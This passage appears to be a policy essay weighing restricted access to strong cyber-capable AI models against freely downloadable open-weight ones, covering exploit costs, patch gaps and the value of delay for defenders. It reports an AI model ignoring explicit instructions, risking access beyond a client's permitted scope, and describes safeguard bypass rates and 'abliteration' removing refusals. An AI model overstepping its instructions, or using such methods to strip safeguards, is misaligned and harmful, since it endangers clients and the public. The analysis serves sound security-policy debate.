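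Zhipu built safeguards into GLM-5.3 that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained it to reject malicious tasks, Baptista and Chen reported. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Someone with the weights can also alter the model itself. Anthropic's researchers used "abliteration", which finds the internal activity associated with refusing and removes it, and the altered GLM-5.3 still did most of its normal work.

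Building exploits with these models is also cheap. Anthropic gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recent Chrome flaw and one other known flaw, and the model combined the two flaws into an exploit. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention, eight hours of the model's time and $20.40 at Zhipu's prices. The developer jyn concluded in *a year to fix security* that anyone with some savings could run this model on attacks day and night.

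There is little evidence about how many attackers have switched to open-weight models. Anthropic's published cases suggest that some still prefer closed ones. Criminals stole API keys, and one group attacked about 30 AI companies while trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, which they would have had little reason to do if a free download served them just as well. But Anthropic can see only the attackers who stayed, so its reports can't be used to count those who left.

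An open model can substitute for a restricted one if it is good enough for the particular target, the attacker can run or rent it, and it still works after he removes the refusals. All three conditions seem to hold for small, poorly defended networks. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack such networks on its own once it had initial access. No one has shown that an open model is good enough to attack a network like Zero Energy, and it is unknown how much open models can help a skilled biologist.

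Honest people who were refused can switch as well. Baptista and Chen write that Zhipu presented GLM-5.3 as an answer to the restrictions on Mythos, arguing that open-source maintainers and small security teams should have strong defensive tools too. A freelance penetration tester whom neither Daybreak Red nor Anthropic's Red Team Access will consider can download GLM-5.3 and use it on her client's network with the client's permission. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

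Open models also attract these users because nobody can withdraw them. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 four days after the US government's order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for everyone. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) reported that the suspension had raised concerns about relying on American AI and given Chinese rivals an opening.

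However, the freelancer gets a less reliable tool. GLM-5.3 repeatedly output code it had memorized even when Irregular explicitly told it not to. On a client's network, an agent that ignores instructions could access machines her contract doesn't allow her to touch, putting her in breach of the contract or the law.

If the open-weight GLM-5.3 is nearly as good as a model that requires an identity check, refusing an honest freelancer access to the restricted model does them little harm, but it also does little to protect the public.

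### What a delay is worth

Defenders of access programs can accept nearly all of this and still argue that the programs are meant only to create a delay, as Project Glasswing was. AISI calls the months between a closed model's release and the release of an open equivalent "preparation time."

Mozilla is the best example of a defender that used the time. It fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox within weeks of getting Mythos Preview, and its article *The zero-days are numbered* predicts that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." According to Mozilla, browser makers had until now aimed at most to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with almost unlimited budgets could afford them. Even jyn, who thinks the spread of GLM-5.3-Flash is a disaster, credits Project Glasswing and Daybreak with a lot of good work beforehand.

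Mozilla employs security engineers, controls its own code and can update most users' browsers automatically. How much a delay helps other organizations depends on how quickly they can fix flaws and deploy the fixes. Suppose an organization has a number of flaws that a model can find on the day vetted defenders get access to it, and removes half of the remaining flaws in each period of a fixed length. The table shows the share left when an open model arrives.

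| Time to fix half the remaining flaws | Left after 4 months | Left after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6% | 1% |
| 90 days | 40% | 20% |
| One year | 80% | 67% |

These rates are invented, and real repairs don't follow a smooth curve because teams usually fix the worst flaws first. But the table shows why the same delay can be decisive for a browser and almost useless for a hospital. For an organization in the last row, three more months of delay make far less difference than moving up a row. Glasswing's published totals, about one patch for every 14 flaws by October, look closer to the bottom of the table than the top, although many of those flaws had been found recently.

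A finished patch can also put people who haven't installed it at greater risk, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. This used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working exploits from eight of them. It also built eight exploits from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code it could not see, and each gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

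Open-weight models can now exploit browser flaws too. Firefox is open source, so its fixes are public before the next version reaches users. Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn those fixes into exploits that needed only one click from the victim. It succeeded for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes that early access helped Mozilla make therefore protect only browsers that have received the update.

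Even a rumor of a software flaw may be enough for AI agents to find it. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, relays the account of an open-source developer whose agents found a flaw when he knew only roughly what it concerned. Open-source projects normally tell a few people about a flaw under embargo while they prepare a fix, which relies on hints being harmless.

The NCSC advises organizations to install patches within hours instead of days, to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems they can't patch, and to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. The advice is sound, but many small organizations can't follow it. In The Next Web's article, Papadatos, a critic of open releases, replies to Delangue that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

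Access checks still clearly limit who can use the strongest model. No public result shows an open model solving Zero Energy, and an attacker who wants GPT-6 Astra's full hacking ability has to get past OpenAI's safeguards or its vetting.

Open models are cheaper per attempt than the closed models they match, so restrictions that push attackers to open models raise the number of failed attempts rather than the price of each one. At Kimi K3's success rate on The Last Ones, an AISI test range, an attacker would expect to need ten attempts for each success, compared with one or two at the rate of the best closed models. Failed attempts had no consequences on that range because it had no defenders, but on a monitored network each one could alert the people watching it.

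### A fixed level of danger, or the distance to the frontier

People who disagree about the value of a gate are often measuring different things. Lag is the time an open model takes to reach a level that a closed one has already reached. Distance to the frontier is the gap between the best open and closed models on the same day. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a snapshot from June in which GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, while Claude Fable 5 scored 60. The open model could be described as almost caught up by the first measure or well behind by the second.

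Which of them matters depends on the victim. A small company with old software and no security staff is in danger once any capable model is free to download. Restricting access to GPT-6 Cyber won't protect it, and neither will a bank using GPT-6 Cyber to find its own flaws. For that company, the fixed level matters, and Saxe is right that GLM-5.2 was the more urgent problem.

For a bank or a browser maker, the gap between open models and the frontier matters more. If its engineers search for flaws with a model half a year ahead of the attackers', they can expect to find and fix most of the flaws before the attackers find them. This holds as long as the company has the better model, uses it on every new version of its software and installs fixes faster than the open models improve. It also has to repeat the search with each generation of models, since new ones find flaws that the last one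 missed, as GPT-6 Cyber did in Firefox. The gap could shrink through distillation, or it could stay wide because American companies have more data and more of the best chips, as Pukar Hamal of the AI company SecurityPal told Axios.

The distance argument implies that if a gate is meant to withhold what attackers can't get elsewhere, its threshold should rise whenever open models improve, but the companies have been slow to accept this. IAPS made a similar suggestion in 2025. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tiers instead sort requests mainly by the kind of work, with exploit writing on one side and defensive analysis on the other. In August, Daybreak Blue let GPT-5.6 Sol complete 2% of OpenAI's test requests for advanced attacks. Two weeks later, Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3, whose refusals anyone can remove. Refusing a verified freelancer an exploit that GLM-5.3 can write no longer protects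 much. The least skilled applicants would still gain from OpenAI's hosted models, which OpenAI could argue are easier to use and more reliable than a download with its refusals removed. But an ID check is also most likely to deter these applicants.

Developers of open-weight models can restrict access only before they release the weights. Zhipu gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 for two weeks before publishing its weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Google gave Fairwind members a head start of about the same length with Gemini 4 Argon.

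In biology, the fixed level of capability matters most, because a head start helps defenders much less there. If an open model gave a skilled person serious help with a dangerous virus, a better closed model would not make up for it. The restrictions on Mythos and GPT-Rosalind can therefore delay the point at which such help is openly available, but they can't reduce the danger after that. The extra months are most useful if governments and companies use them to work on later barriers, such as the screening of DNA orders.
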